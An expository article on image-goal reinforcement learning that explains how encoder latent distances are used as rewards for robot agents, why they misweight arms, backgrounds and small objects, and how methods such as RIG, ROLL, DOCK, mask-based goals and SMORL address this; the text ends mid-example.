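# Object-centric and task-relevant encoders for image-goal agents: can they make latent distance track the task?

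## How a distance between images becomes a reward, and how it misleads

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the policy, by trial and error. A reward function scores the result of each action, and training changes the policy to increase the total of future scores. The standard setting has one task and one reward function. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy for many tasks by giving it both its view of the present situation and a description of the one it should bring about. In their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) trace the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Its modern form dates from 2015, when Schaul and colleagues trained one neural network to estimate future reward for many goals, including goals it had not met in training. Colas and colleagues define a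 goal as a compact code for what the agent should reach, together with a function that measures progress towards it.

An image-goal agent receives its goal as a picture, called the goal image. For example, someone puts a puck where it should end up and photographs the table with the robot's camera. This is convenient because nobody has to write down the objects' coordinates or decide in advance how many objects the scene may contain. But the agent also needs a way to measure progress, and comparing the images pixel by pixel works poorly. The current and goal images differ only where the puck is and where it should be, so the pixel difference is about the same whether the puck is one puck's width from its target or at the far end of the table.

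The usual way around this is to use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector. The distance between the vectors for the current camera image and the goal image, called the latent distance, then measures progress. Colas and colleagues describe a dense reward, which rises steadily as the distance shrinks, and a sparse reward, which is 1 once the distance falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Both rewards depend on the encoder, but the person who set the task cares whether the real puck ended up where it should. This ground-truth success has to be measured from the simulator's own record of object positions or by hand, since a measurement taken through the encoder would inherit the encoder's mistakes.

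### The β-VAE

Early image-goal methods mostly used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight β. It consists of two networks. The encoder maps an image x to a Gaussian distribution over vectors z, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. The decoder takes a sample from that distribution and redraws x from it. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

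The left-hand term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original pixels, averaged over samples of z. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed standard Gaussian p. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) interpret this divergence as an upper bound on the information z can carry about the image, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With β = 1, this is the ordinary variational autoencoder. A larger β penalizes each nat more heavily, so the code has to leave out some information about the image.

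Neither term refers to a task. The encoder never receives a reward or a label for which pixels belong to the puck.

### RIG, step by step

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, built a complete image-goal agent on this encoder and called it RIG. The aim was a robot that could practise alone, with no access to object positions and no hand-written reward. It works like this:

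1. A simple exploration policy moves the arm about and collects images (10,000 for most of the simulated tasks, 100 for plain reaching). The β-VAE trains on these images, with β = 5. Values between 1 and 10 worked.
2. From then on the code for an image is the mean of the encoder's Gaussian, z = e(s). RIG fits a new Gaussian to the codes of all the training images, so that it can draw plausible codes at will.
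3. At the start of each episode RIG draws a code z_g from that Gaussian. This is an imagined goal: no one has photographed it, and it may match no scene exactly. The policy takes z and z_g as inputs and acts for a fixed number of steps.
4. After each action the reward is r = −‖z′ − z_g‖, where z′ is the code of the new camera image.
5. Every transition (code, action, next code, goal) goes into a memory, and training draws on it repeatedly. Often RIG swaps the stored goal for another one and recomputes the reward.
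6. A standard learning algorithm updates the policy along with a Q-function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given action under a given goal. At intervals the β-VAE trains further on the images the policy has since met.
7. At test time a person supplies a goal image, the encoder turns it into z_g, and the policy runs.

The fifth step is goal relabelling. The effect of moving the arm left doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so one transition can serve as training data for any number of goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2017, hindsight experience replay, which takes the substitute goals from states that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. RIG takes half of its substitute goals that way and draws the other half from the fitted Gaussian. On the simulated pushing task, this mixture beat either source alone by a wide margin.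 Relabelling takes little work here because the reward is calculated from the codes, so nobody has to render or photograph the new goal.

Nair and colleagues also tried weighting each coordinate's error by the encoder's precision (one over its variance). The plain Euclidean distance did better, and they suspected that tiny variances had produced very large rewards. *ROLL* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) squares the distance, so the reward is r = −‖z_t − z_g‖². The arithmetic below uses this squared form, which ranks single states in the same order as the unsquared distance.

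In simulated pushing, the method came close to an agent that could read the object positions directly. On a real Sawyer arm, after about 25,000 samples, the puck ended 4.5 cm from its target on average (standard deviation 2.5), against 14.9 cm (5.4) for hindsight experience replay on raw pixels. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand over 15 test runs because the robot had no access to the puck's true position. For the same reason, their learning curve for real pushing plots the latent reward, which rises whenever the codes get closer, regardless of where the puck moves.

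The simulated pushing task also favours a whole-image distance, because its underlying goal specifies positions for both the puck and the robot's hand, and the evaluation includes the arm's error. An encoding that contains the arm is the right one if the person wants the arm matched too, but most people who ask a robot to move a puck presumably don't mind where the hand finishes.

RIG is an older method, but its distance is still in use. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM among recent world models whose planners search for the action sequence with the predicted encoding closest to that of the goal image. These world models are networks that predict the next encoding from the current one and an action.

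### What pixel reconstruction puts into the code

The decoder's log-probability is a sum over pixels, so a feature of the scene affects training in proportion to the number of pixels it changes. Suppose the arm covers 1,000 pixels of an image and the puck covers 40. If the code omits the puck, the decoder paints table in its place and gets about 40 pixels wrong. If the code misplaces the arm by half its width, the decoder gets about 1,000 pixels wrong, half where the arm is missing and half where it shouldn't be. With β = 5, encoding an extra nat of information improves the training objective only if it raises the log-probability of the pixels by more than 5 nats. The arm's position easily meets that threshold, but the puck's may not.

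Burgess and colleagues showed directly which factors a model encodes first when its information is limited. Their images contained one white shape on a black background, varying in position, size, type of shape and rotation. They gave a simplified model the true values of these factors, let it learn how much noise to add to each, and raised the permitted information from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats the model kept only position. At 7.3 nats the reconstructed images also had the right size, at 15.4 the right type of shape, and at 23.8 the right rotation. The smaller codes would have given no information about rotation to an agent whose task was to turn the shape. The experiment used a single shape and no robot, so applying the result to an arm and a puck is an inference.

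This fits what others have found in practice. *Xp-GAN* (2021), which presents a system for generating videos with several controllable objects, reports that variational autoencoders trained on images with small objects redraw only the background. The system therefore trains an ordinary autoencoder on such frames, subtracts its output from the original, and keeps the difference as a mask of the objects. The opposite error also occurs. According to *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026), a reconstruction objective with an expressive decoder can favour encoding noise and other details irrelevant to the code's purpose.

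The content an encoder does keep also gets unequal weight in the latent distance. An encoder can transmit more about a factor by reducing the noise on its coordinate or by spreading the means of different images further apart. RIG uses the mean as its code, so spreading the means directly increases the latent distance. Other things equal, the features that reduce pixel reconstruction error the most should also affect the reward the most.

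Encoders that don't redraw pixels have a similar bias. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a planner whose distance uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on simulated Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm handles an object. They placed the arm and object independently, in 30 configurations per task, and compared two errors: the hand 5 cm out of place with the object correct, and the object off target by its success threshold with the hand correct. Across nine object tasks, the distance penalized the misplaced hand 2.6 to 14 times as much as the off-target object. With raw pixels, the ratio was between 6.3 and 35. In the DINOv2 distance, the image patches showing the robot made up about half the picture but 72 to 79% of the squared distance.

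### An arm and a puck

The distance can fail in two separate ways, by counting irrelevant content or by leaving out relevant content. A made-up toy example shows why the distinction matters.

Suppose the latent is two numbers, (arm, puck), each giving that object's distance from its place in the goal image. The goal is then (0, 0), and the reward is minus the squared distance to it. At the start, the puck is 0.5 from its goal position. The goal image shows the arm and the puck some distance apart, so pushing the puck to its goal position leaves the arm out of position.

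| What the agent does | Arm off by | Puck off by | Cost, latent (arm, puck) | Cost, latent (arm) | Puck home? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligns the arm, leaves the puck | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Pushes the puck home, arm ends elsewhere | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Pushes the puck home, then returns the arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If the agent has time for only one of the first two, it leaves the puck where it is, because 0.25 is less than 0.64. Wang and colleagues saw this behaviour in Skew-Fit, a later method with the same kind of whole-image encoder, which aligned the arm and ignored the puck. The distance is still smallest for the third row, so it ranks the best outcome correctly but misranks the partial ones. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or has a short episode, mostly has to choose between partial outcomes. Multiplying the arm's squared error by a weight w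 below about 0.39 would fix this, because pushing the puck would then give the smaller distance (0.64w < 0.25).

If the latent omits the puck, as a β-VAE's may when the puck is small, aligning the arm brings the cost to exactly 0 with the puck untouched. The full solution in the third row also has a cost of 0, so the distance doesn't distinguish them. More time, a stronger optimiser or a different weight on the arm doesn't help, because the latent contains no information about the puck.

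Real encoders often retain the object but give it little weight in the latent distance. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that an object's position and orientation can be accurately readable from the latent and still hardly affect the distance. Sakib and colleagues found this in DINOv2 features. A simple linear readout located the object to within 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold, although distance in those features mostly reflected the robot. Showing that an encoder contains the object is therefore weak evidence that its latent distance will make a good reward. It does show that the object could be given more weight, which is impossible when the code omits the puck.

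### Two tests

Claims that an encoder fixes these problems rest on two kinds of evidence.

The correlation test measures whether the latent distance from an image to a goal image rises with the true object distance, using a set of images for which the simulator knows where the object is. The success test checks whether optimising the latent distance produces ground-truth success, by training the policy or running the planner and then measuring where the object ended up. Wang and colleagues ran both tests, with the puck's position, the ball's position or the door's angle as the true quantity.

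A single overall correlation can hide how well latent distance tracks true distance at different ranges. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) compared the two for 7,140 pairs of positions in Two-Room, a simulated world in which a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. The correlation was 0.426 overall, 0.668 for pairs under 20 units apart, and below 0.13 beyond 40 units. Past about 120 units it turned negative, so a planner could move away from its goal while its objective improved. On the same task, You et al. used one start and one goal and ranked every position by the length of the shortest walkable path. The rank correlation with latent distance was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole map. The figures from the two studies aren't directly comparable, but in both, latent distance was informative only over short distances.

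An encoder can hold exactly the right content and still give a poor distance. In Two-Room, the image depends only on the dot's position. Maps that You and colleagues built from each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, so the latents did encode that position, but the straight-line distance between them doesn't account for the wall. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) reports the same problem for a ball that has to take a detour to its goal.

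An encoder can pass the correlation test and still fail the success test. A correlation averages over states that the experimenter picked, whereas an optimiser searches for low cost, so it ends up wherever the cost is lower than it should be. Suppose latent distance equals true distance in all but one of 1,000 states, and that one state, at the far end of the table, has the lowest cost of all. The correlation is still about 0.99, but a planner that can reach that state will go there. In Two-Room, the false minima were wide enough to trap the dot far from its goal in every failed episode, and success fell from about 90% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

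The result also depends on which true quantity the latent distance is tested against. On Push-T, where a pusher has to bring a T-shaped block to a given pose, Sakib and colleagues measured how often the latent distance correctly ordered two neighbouring states by their closeness to the goal, where chance is 0.5. When they counted closeness in hops on a graph built from recorded frames, the score was 0.91 one hop from the goal and 0.74 six hops away. When they used the block's own progress instead, it was 0.54. With the goal 150 steps away, the planner solved 5% of episodes, and it often brought the pusher into place but not the block.

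With a world model there is a further complication, because the planner never sees the future it scores. *PhyLatent* (2026) separates two costs for an action sequence A:

J_pred(A) = ‖ẑ(A) − z_g‖² and J_obs(A) = ‖z(o_A) − z_g‖²

Here ẑ(A) is the encoding the model predicts, and z(o_A) is the encoding of the image that results from carrying out A. A plan can fail because the prediction was wrong, even if the distance is sound. To rule this out on Meta-World, Sakib and colleagues ran every candidate sequence in an exact copy of the simulator and used the encoder only to score the last frame. The planner solved 0 of 72 object episodes, so the distance caused the failures there.

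The same experiment shows that the success test isn't enough on its own either. When Sakib and colleagues kept that distance but replaced the final goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, the planner solved 65 of the 72. The robot arm still accounted for most of the distance, but an arm that follows the recorded poses closely enough also pushes the object to the right place, even though the object contributes little to the distance.

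## Masking out the robot and the background

A whole-image distance rewards the arm for returning to its pose in the goal image. The most direct remedy is to remove the arm from both images before comparing them, as ROLL (Wang et al., 2020) does. ROLL extends Skew-Fit, which encodes the whole image, but ROLL's β-VAE receives only images of the object. ROLL's reward has the same form as RIG's.

### From camera image to object

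A mask labels each pixel of an image as belonging to a chosen object or not. ROLL builds its masks from recordings of the robot moving alone:

1. The arm moves at random above an empty table while the camera records 2,000 images.
2. A standard background-subtraction algorithm learns which colours each pixel normally shows. A pixel that departs from them by more than a threshold counts as foreground. Only the arm moves in these images, so the foreground is the arm.
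3. The foreground pixels serve as labels for training a segmentation network, which learns to pick out the arm in an image. Nobody has to label a picture by hand.
4. Someone puts an object on the table. The background model now marks both arm and object as foreground, the segmentation network marks the arm, and subtracting one from the other leaves the object mask.
5. ROLL blanks out everything outside the mask and trains a second β-VAE, the object-VAE, on the result. The training set is 2,000 images with the object in random positions.

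Wang and colleagues keep the whole-image encoder, which they call the scene-VAE, because the policy needs the arm's position to push anything. The policy takes in the scene code of the current image and the object code of the goal, while the reward compares only object codes. The goals the agent sets itself in training also come from the object-VAE, so they specify the puck's position but not the arm's. In the arm-and-puck example, this amounts to a latent that encodes only the puck. Aligning the arm leaves a cost of 0.25, and pushing the puck to its goal brings the cost to 0 wherever the arm ends up.

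### When the arm covers the object

Deleting the arm causes a problem when the arm covers the puck, because the segmented image is then empty and its code carries no information about the puck's position. This happens often because the arm has to be next to the puck to push it.

ROLL handles occlusion with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one frame to the next. The LSTM takes the object-VAE's code for each frame and outputs the code that the reward uses. Wang and colleagues rely on objects mostly moving smoothly and on the arm usually covering them for only a few frames, so the earlier positions should be enough to estimate the present one.

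Training the LSTM only to reproduce its input would teach it to copy the useless code of an empty frame. ROLL therefore adds a matching loss. It takes a recorded sequence of segmented images and encodes it as z_1, …, z_T. It then picks a frame t, deletes half of the object's pixels in that frame, and encodes the damaged sequence as z*_1, …, z*_T. The loss is the average squared difference from the damaged frame onward:

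L = 1/(T − t + 1) · Σ_{i=t}^{T} ‖z_i − z*_i‖²

The sum runs to the end of the sequence because the memory carries the effect of the damaged frame forward. To make the loss small, the LSTM has to use the frames before t to fill in the missing information. ROLL similarly penalizes the object-VAE when its code for a damaged image is far from its code for the intact one.

Wang and colleagues tested this by deleting 85% of the puck's pixels in one frame of a sequence, finding the intact frame with the nearest code, and measuring the distance between the puck's true positions in the two frames. The average error was about 1 cm with the LSTM and matching loss, 2.2 cm with the LSTM alone, and 3.1 cm with only the object-VAE. Occlusion during pushing can be harder than in this test, because a real arm can cover the puck for several frames in a row. The LSTM also can't help with the goal image, which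 is a single photograph with no earlier frames, so if the arm covers the puck there, the goal code is uninformative.

### ROLL against Skew-Fit

Wang and colleagues compared ROLL with Skew-Fit on five simulated tasks (pushing a puck on an open table, pushing it around hurdles in two layouts, opening a door, and lifting a ball). They trained each method with six random seeds and measured success as the true distance between the object's final and intended positions, or the difference in angle for the door. Skew-Fit was pretrained on the same images as ROLL's scene-VAE, so ROLL had no advantage from those data. ROLL learned much faster and finished closer to the goal on four tasks, while the two methods performed about equally on door opening.

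Skew-Fit did worst in the hurdle tasks, where matching the arm in the goal image conflicts with matching the puck. The puck belongs in the left corridor and the hand in the right one, at least 10 cm away with a hurdle between them. Skew-Fit's policy consistently moved the arm to its pictured position and left the puck where it was, while ROLL's policy moved the puck and ignored the arm's pictured position.

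ROLL also passed the correlation test, with the object-VAE's distance tracking the true object distance much more closely than the scene-VAE's in all five tasks. Masking didn't guarantee this, because a β-VAE can still fail to encode a small puck. Door opening was an exception in that the latent distance improved but final performance didn't. Perhaps a moving door already changes enough of the picture for a whole-image code to give it weight.

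The ablations used the hurdle layout in which the arm largely covers the puck on the best path:

- Without the matching loss, learning was slower and varied widely between seeds.
- Without the LSTM and the matching loss, the policy learned very poorly.
- With the scene-VAE in place of the object-VAE, but with the LSTM and matching loss kept, the policy didn't learn at all.

Removing the arm from the reward was therefore necessary in this task, but it helped little until the system could also handle occlusion. The weight on the object-VAE's matching loss needs some tuning, because larger values helped in this layout but slightly hurt in the other one, where the arm rarely covers the puck.

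### What the subtraction takes for granted

ROLL's mask keeps whatever remains after removing the background and the robot. This works if the background stays still, which in practice requires a fixed camera. If someone bumps the camera or leaves a cup on the table, the new pixels are treated as part of the object. The procedure also doesn't separate objects from one another, so two objects on the table go into the same masked image and the same code, and the reward depends on both.

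The robot segmenter trains on images without objects, and Wang and colleagues found that it worked better after they pasted in artificial distractors made from masks of objects similar to the test objects. The reported results therefore used some prior information about the object, although the method needs none in principle.

They also had no access to their lab during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they ran no trials on a real robot. But they ran the segmentation on a real scene, where shadows and reflections led them to add a second background model based on depth.

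Another drawback of an object-only reward is that nothing in the masked image changes until the arm touches the object, so the reward is the same whether the arm approaches or moves away. ROLL depends on exploration to produce the first contacts, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead may never make contact. On Meta-World, Sakib and colleagues trained a cost function that measured the distance from hand to object before contact and from object to goal afterwards. It solved 68% of object episodes on average in the exact-simulator test where the whole-image cost function had solved none. The arm's position therefore matters before contact, even though it shouldn't dominate the reward.

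### Masking a pretrained encoder

ROLL trains its object-VAE from scratch on masked images. Many recent planners instead start from a large pretrained encoder that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. Applying the mask to those features, if it worked, would avoid the extra training.

*DOCK* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this on 21 simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot has to place an object within 15 cm of its goal. It used exact masks from the simulator and ran every candidate action sequence there, so neither a poor mask nor a poor prediction could explain a failure. It rendered each task with the arm visible and with the arm removed. The table covers DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, and costs that use only the mask. It gives the correlation between each cost and the object's true distance to its goal, over 300 candidate futures per task with the arm removed.

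| Planning cost | Rank correlation | Tasks solved, arm removed | Tasks solved, arm visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance over all patches | 0.045 | 8 | 3 |
| Patch distances weighted by the goal mask | −0.002 | 8 | 2 |
| Distance between average features inside each mask | 0.346 | 9 | 5 |
| Distance between mask centres, in pixels | 0.868 | 9 | 8 |
| Mask centre plus mask size | 0.837 | 10 | 7 |
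| DOCK (trained, see below) | 0.915 | 15 | 12 |
| True object distance | 1.000 | 15 | 15 |

Weighting the patch distances by the mask barely helped, probably because the goal mask selects the place where the object should end up. In the current image, those patches show an empty counter until the object arrives, however close it is. Averaging the features inside the mask worked somewhat better, but the average mostly describes what the object looks like, which is the same wherever the object is.

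Deleting the robot's patches after encoding presumably leaves some of its influence behind, which is a reason to mask pixels before encoding, as ROLL does. In a separate test on six families of manipulation task, Liu and Ding found that background patches made up 64% of the DINOv3 distance, robot patches 33%, and object patches about 3%. The background hardly moves, but in this type of encoder each patch's vector also depends on the rest of the image, so a moving arm can change the vectors of patches that don't show it.

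The mask centre, which uses no encoder, ranked candidate futures very well. It solved only 9 tasks, the same number as the averaged features, whose correlation was much weaker, but it left the object closer to its goal on average (19 cm against 30 cm). The centre's pixel position does not measure depth, and adding the mask's size, a rough clue to depth, raised the number of solved tasks to 10. With the arm visible, the centre's correlation fell to 0.452, probably because the arm covers part or all of the object in many images.

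DOCK closes most of this gap by training the encoder to measure position. When a robot holds an object, the object moves with the gripper, and the robot's joint angles give the gripper's displacement d_ij between frames i and j. Liu and Ding collected 9,951 simulated trajectories of a robot holding an object. They trained a small network f and the last layers of the encoder so that f(z_j) − f(z_i) matches d_ij, where z is the average feature inside the mask. The planning cost is the distance in metres between f(z) for the current image and f(z) for the goal image.

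With the arm removed, this cost solved 15 of the 21 tasks, as many as a planner given the true object distance. That planner also failed five of the other six. In the sixth, the object wasn't visible in the goal image, so there was no mask from which to compute the cost. The result comes from one training seed per model and perfect masks, but it suggests that a mask helps most when it determines what the encoder trains on.

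### The mask as the goal

A mask can also replace the goal image. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth channel to each colour frame from a camera mounted near the robot's gripper. The channel is white inside a box around the target object and black elsewhere, and the system recomputes it at every step. The box comes from the object's true position in the simulator, from a pretrained object detector, or, for a wheeled robot that had to drive to a coloured sticker, from a colour filter.

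This goal specifies which object to reach but not where the object should end up, so the task differs from ROLL's. But the policy doesn't need to learn what each object looks like. Shahriar and colleagues trained two simulated arms on 15 everyday objects and tested them on those and on five new ones. Agents given this goal came within 10 cm of the target in 99.9% of trials with both sets of objects. Agents given the target's true 3D position did so in 98.9% and 98.8% of trials, respectively. Agents learned poorly when the goal was a close-up photograph of the target, a text embedding or an object number.

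Those success rates are for the mask as a description of the goal. The reward in these runs was still the true distance between gripper and object, which the simulator supplied. In a separate experiment, Shahriar and colleagues replaced that distance with a reward computed from the mask. If R′ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, the reward is

R_mask = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

This comes to 0 for an empty mask, 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the image, 0.46 at 10% and 0.99 at 50%. The curve is steep at the start so that a distant object, which covers few pixels, still gives a usable signal. Agents trained on this reward reached the target in about as many steps as agents trained on the true distance, and their training was more stable. Training still used the simulator's distance to give the agent a bonus of 5 for coming within 10 cm of the target.

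### What a growing mask rewards

The mask covers more of the image as the camera gets closer to the object, so the reward rises even if the object doesn't move. This is what the designer wants for a reaching task, but you can't tell from the reward alone whether the arm is about to grasp the object or is merely close to it.

Even in reaching, the agent could gain reward by staying near the object without finishing. An agent that keeps the target at 10% of the image collects 0.46 per step, so after 11 steps it has earned more than the completion bonus (ignoring discounting). Shahriar and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward at every step, which they say speeds up training, and this also means that each extra step lowers the total reward.

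Lifting required several additions. The agent received the mask reward only when the target's mask lay in the region between the gripper's fingers. The policy also received touch signals when the fingers met the object, and there were separate rewards for contact, for raising the object and for reaching the target height of 30 cm. With these additions, nine of eleven seeds lifted the object in more than 90% of trials. With the true 3D position as the goal and a distance reward for the approach, only two did. In the failed runs the arm hovered near the object without grasping it, which is evidence against distance rewards. No system in the lifting comparison used the mask's area without the finger region, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain area reward would give the same result.

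A real-robot study gives more direct evidence that a good view and a good grasp can come apart. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, trained a robot arm to search shelves and cabinets for a toy with its wrist camera. Two pretrained models, DINO-X and Grounded SAM, located and segmented the toy in recorded images, and the reward had three terms:

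R = 0.5 · r_dist + 0.3 · r_area + 10 · r_overlap

Here r_dist rises as the toy approaches a target spot in the upper part of the image, r_area grows with the mask, and r_overlap is 1 once the mask sufficiently overlaps a square around that spot. The overlap term dominates because the other two add up to at most 0.8. All three terms measure where the toy appears in the image or how large it is. Once the toy was in sight, a separate general-purpose policy, π0, took over and tried to grasp it.

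In the four search tasks, the trained policy scored between 73 and 92% on a rubric for finding, approaching and keeping sight of the toy. π0 then grasped the toy in 40 to 50% of trials. π0's own unreliability surely explains part of this gap. But a baseline trained on the same reward, whose value estimates had no access to the masks, scored 79.6% for searching on one bookshelf and led to no successful grasps there.

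### When the detector is wrong

Simulated experiments can use perfect masks. On a real robot, the mask usually comes from a pretrained detector that finds an object from a text description, so the quality of the reward depends on that detector.

Shahriar and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with exact masks and moved it to a real UR10e arm, where the detector Grounding DINO supplied the masks. The arm came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with each of two sets that included new ones, with 25 trials per set. For one of the new sets, the average final distance was 13 cm, close to the 15 cm limit for success. These trials tested reaching, and when the researchers extended the work to pick-and-place, a scripted routine did the grasping.

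They also trained a Franka arm from scratch on the real robot, with a detector providing both the goal channel and the reward. The arm learned to reach four stationary objects within 60,000 steps with Detic as the detector, but it failed with Grounding DINO, which often reported the target where there was none. The agent pursued the reward from these false masks.

False masks hurt policies even when the reward is correct. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (Wang, Bellinger and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulated study, used the true distance as the reward and the mask only as the goal. On familiar objects, policies that trained on exact masks and switched to Grounding DINO's for the test succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for policies that trained on Grounding DINO's masks. Clutter made the detector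 worse. On new objects, the policies trained on exact masks succeeded 82% of the time when the target was alone on the table and 67% when two other objects were beside it. These figures overstate how well the robot grasped, because the test counted a single finger touching the object as a successful grasp.

The search robot tolerated much noisier labels. Hu, Wang and colleagues flagged an episode as mislabelled if its reward spiked during the first 30% of its steps, before the toy should have been in clear view. By this measure, 69% of the episodes for one bookshelf were mislabelled, but the policy still scored 81% for searching there. One possible explanation is that the policy learned these tasks only from recorded human demonstrations, without trial and error, so it couldn't seek out false detections as the Franka arm did.

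## Rewarding one object at a time

ROLL's mask removes the robot from the latent distance, but the remaining objects still share one vector and one reward. With several pucks, the vector may not encode which feature belongs to which puck, and the agent has to learn to place them all at once.

### One vector for several objects

Suppose an encoder outputs four numbers, each 1 or 0, for whether the image contains something red, something blue, something on the left and something on the right. An image with the red puck on the left and the blue puck on the right gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does an image with the pucks swapped, so the latent distance between them is 0. An agent whose goal image shows one arrangement would get the full reward for the other.

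Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear, whose separate features describe a green apple and a red pear equally well. They treat it as a symptom of the binding problem, the difficulty neural networks have in combining information held in different parts of the network, such as the colour and position of one object. They trace this difficulty to the network's architecture and weights, which largely determine how information flows and stay the same for every image after training.

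The four-number encoder is an extreme case. If every training image contains one red and one blue puck, a β-VAE can avoid the ambiguity by using separate coordinates for each puck's position. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, measured how well a variational autoencoder separates puck coordinates in scenes with three pucks. Their score, the mutual information gap, is high when one latent coordinate is much more informative than any other about a given puck coordinate. The autoencoder scored low. They suggest that the pucks' coordinates all vary by the same amount, which makes them hard to separate.

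With a low score, nobody can pick out the part of the vector that describes the red puck and reward the agent for that part alone. A low score doesn't by itself spoil the latent distance, because rotating the latent space mixes all the coordinates but leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged.

The reward therefore has to cover the whole scene, which makes learning harder. Suppose the red and blue pucks are each 0.5 from their goal positions, so the distance over both is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. The agent pushes the red puck to its goal position but knocks the blue one to 0.75 from its own. The distance is now 0.75, so the reward is lower than at the start, although the agent has solved half of the task.

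### SCALOR's codes

SMORL, the system that Zadaianchuk and colleagues built, gives each object its own vector. Its encoder is SCALOR, which Jiang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2019), in *SCALOR*, designed to split a video into objects without any labels. SCALOR describes each object with three kinds of latent variable:

- "Presence" records whether the object is in the scene.
- "Where" holds the object's centre, its size in the image and its depth relative to other objects.
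- "What" is a short vector that describes its appearance.

The background has a separate vector. The decoder draws each object from its "what", places it according to its "where" and combines the results with the background. Training uses the same kind of objective as the β-VAE.

SCALOR finds the objects in a new frame in two stages. First, a small recurrent network for each known object searches a window centred on the object's last position. Jiang and colleagues justify the window by noting that objects can't move far in a short time. Second, SCALOR divides the image into a grid and lets each cell propose a new object, but rejects any proposal that overlaps too much with a tracked object. Without this rejection, the network tended to rediscover the objects in every frame, because describing the contents of a cell is easier than finding a particular object again.

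SCALOR has no information about which objects matter to the task. It treats the robot arm as one more object, and in SMORL's scenes it occasionally detected a patch of bare table as an object.

### Training on one object's goal

SMORL follows the same outline as RIG but sets goals for single objects:

1. A random policy moves the arm and collects 10,000 images, on which SCALOR trains.
2. SMORL fits a distribution to the "where" codes of objects with a given "what", so that it can draw plausible positions for each object.
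3. At the start of an episode, SCALOR encodes the first image. SMORL picks one detected object at random, keeps its "what" and draws a new "where". The goal might be the red puck at a spot on the right of the table.
4. The policy acts for 15 or 20 steps, with a reward that depends only on the chosen object.
5. SMORL relabels stored transitions as RIG does, but it replaces only the goal's "where", either with a position the same object reached later in the episode (40% of the time) or with a fresh draw from the fitted distribution (50%).
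6. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy.

SMORL's goals combine the appearance of an object on the table with a position where similar objects have been, whereas RIG's imagined goals may match no possible scene.

The policy has to accept a set of vectors whose number and order can change, so it begins with an attention layer. The layer computes a query vector q from the goal, and a key k_n and a value v_n from each detected object n. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

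A = Σ_n w_n · v_n, with weights w = softmax(q · k_n / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of 1. An object whose key matches the goal's query gets most of the weight. A small network then turns A and the goal into an action.

The arm's position matters whatever the goal is, so for scenes with two pucks, Zadaianchuk and colleagues added a second attention layer whose queries don't depend on the goal. Removing either layer hurt performance, and removing the goal-dependent one hurt it more.

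At test time a person supplies a goal image, and SCALOR turns it into a set of object codes. The agent takes one code as its sub-goal for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next unsolved one, cycling until every object is close enough to its place or time runs out. SCALOR also detects the arm, so the arm's pose in the goal image can become a sub-goal. The pose then doesn't have to share a single distance with the pucks, though pursuing it can still take up some of the available time.

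### The reward rule

The reward has to identify the goal object in the current image before it can measure how far away it is. SMORL does this by appearance. It finds the detected object k whose "what" is nearest to the goal's:

k = argmin_i ‖z_i^what − z_g^what‖

The reward is then

r = −‖z_k^where − z_g^where‖ if ‖z_k^what − z_g^what‖ < α, and r = r_no_goal otherwise

If the object that looks most like the goal object differs from it by more than the threshold α, SMORL treats the goal object as missing and gives the agent the fixed penalty r_no_goal.

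For an invented example, take α = 1.3 and a penalty of −1.5, the values that SMORL used for rearranging two pucks. The "what" codes in those runs had four numbers, but two are enough here. The goal is the red puck at position (0.5, 0.5), with "what" (2.0, 0.0). SCALOR detects these objects:

- the red puck, with "what" (1.8, 0.1), at (0.1, 0.2)
- the blue puck, with "what" (−1.0, 1.5), at (0.5, 0.6)
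- the arm, with "what" (0.5, −1.5)

| Situation | Nearest match | "What" distance | "Where" distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pucks visible | Red puck | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
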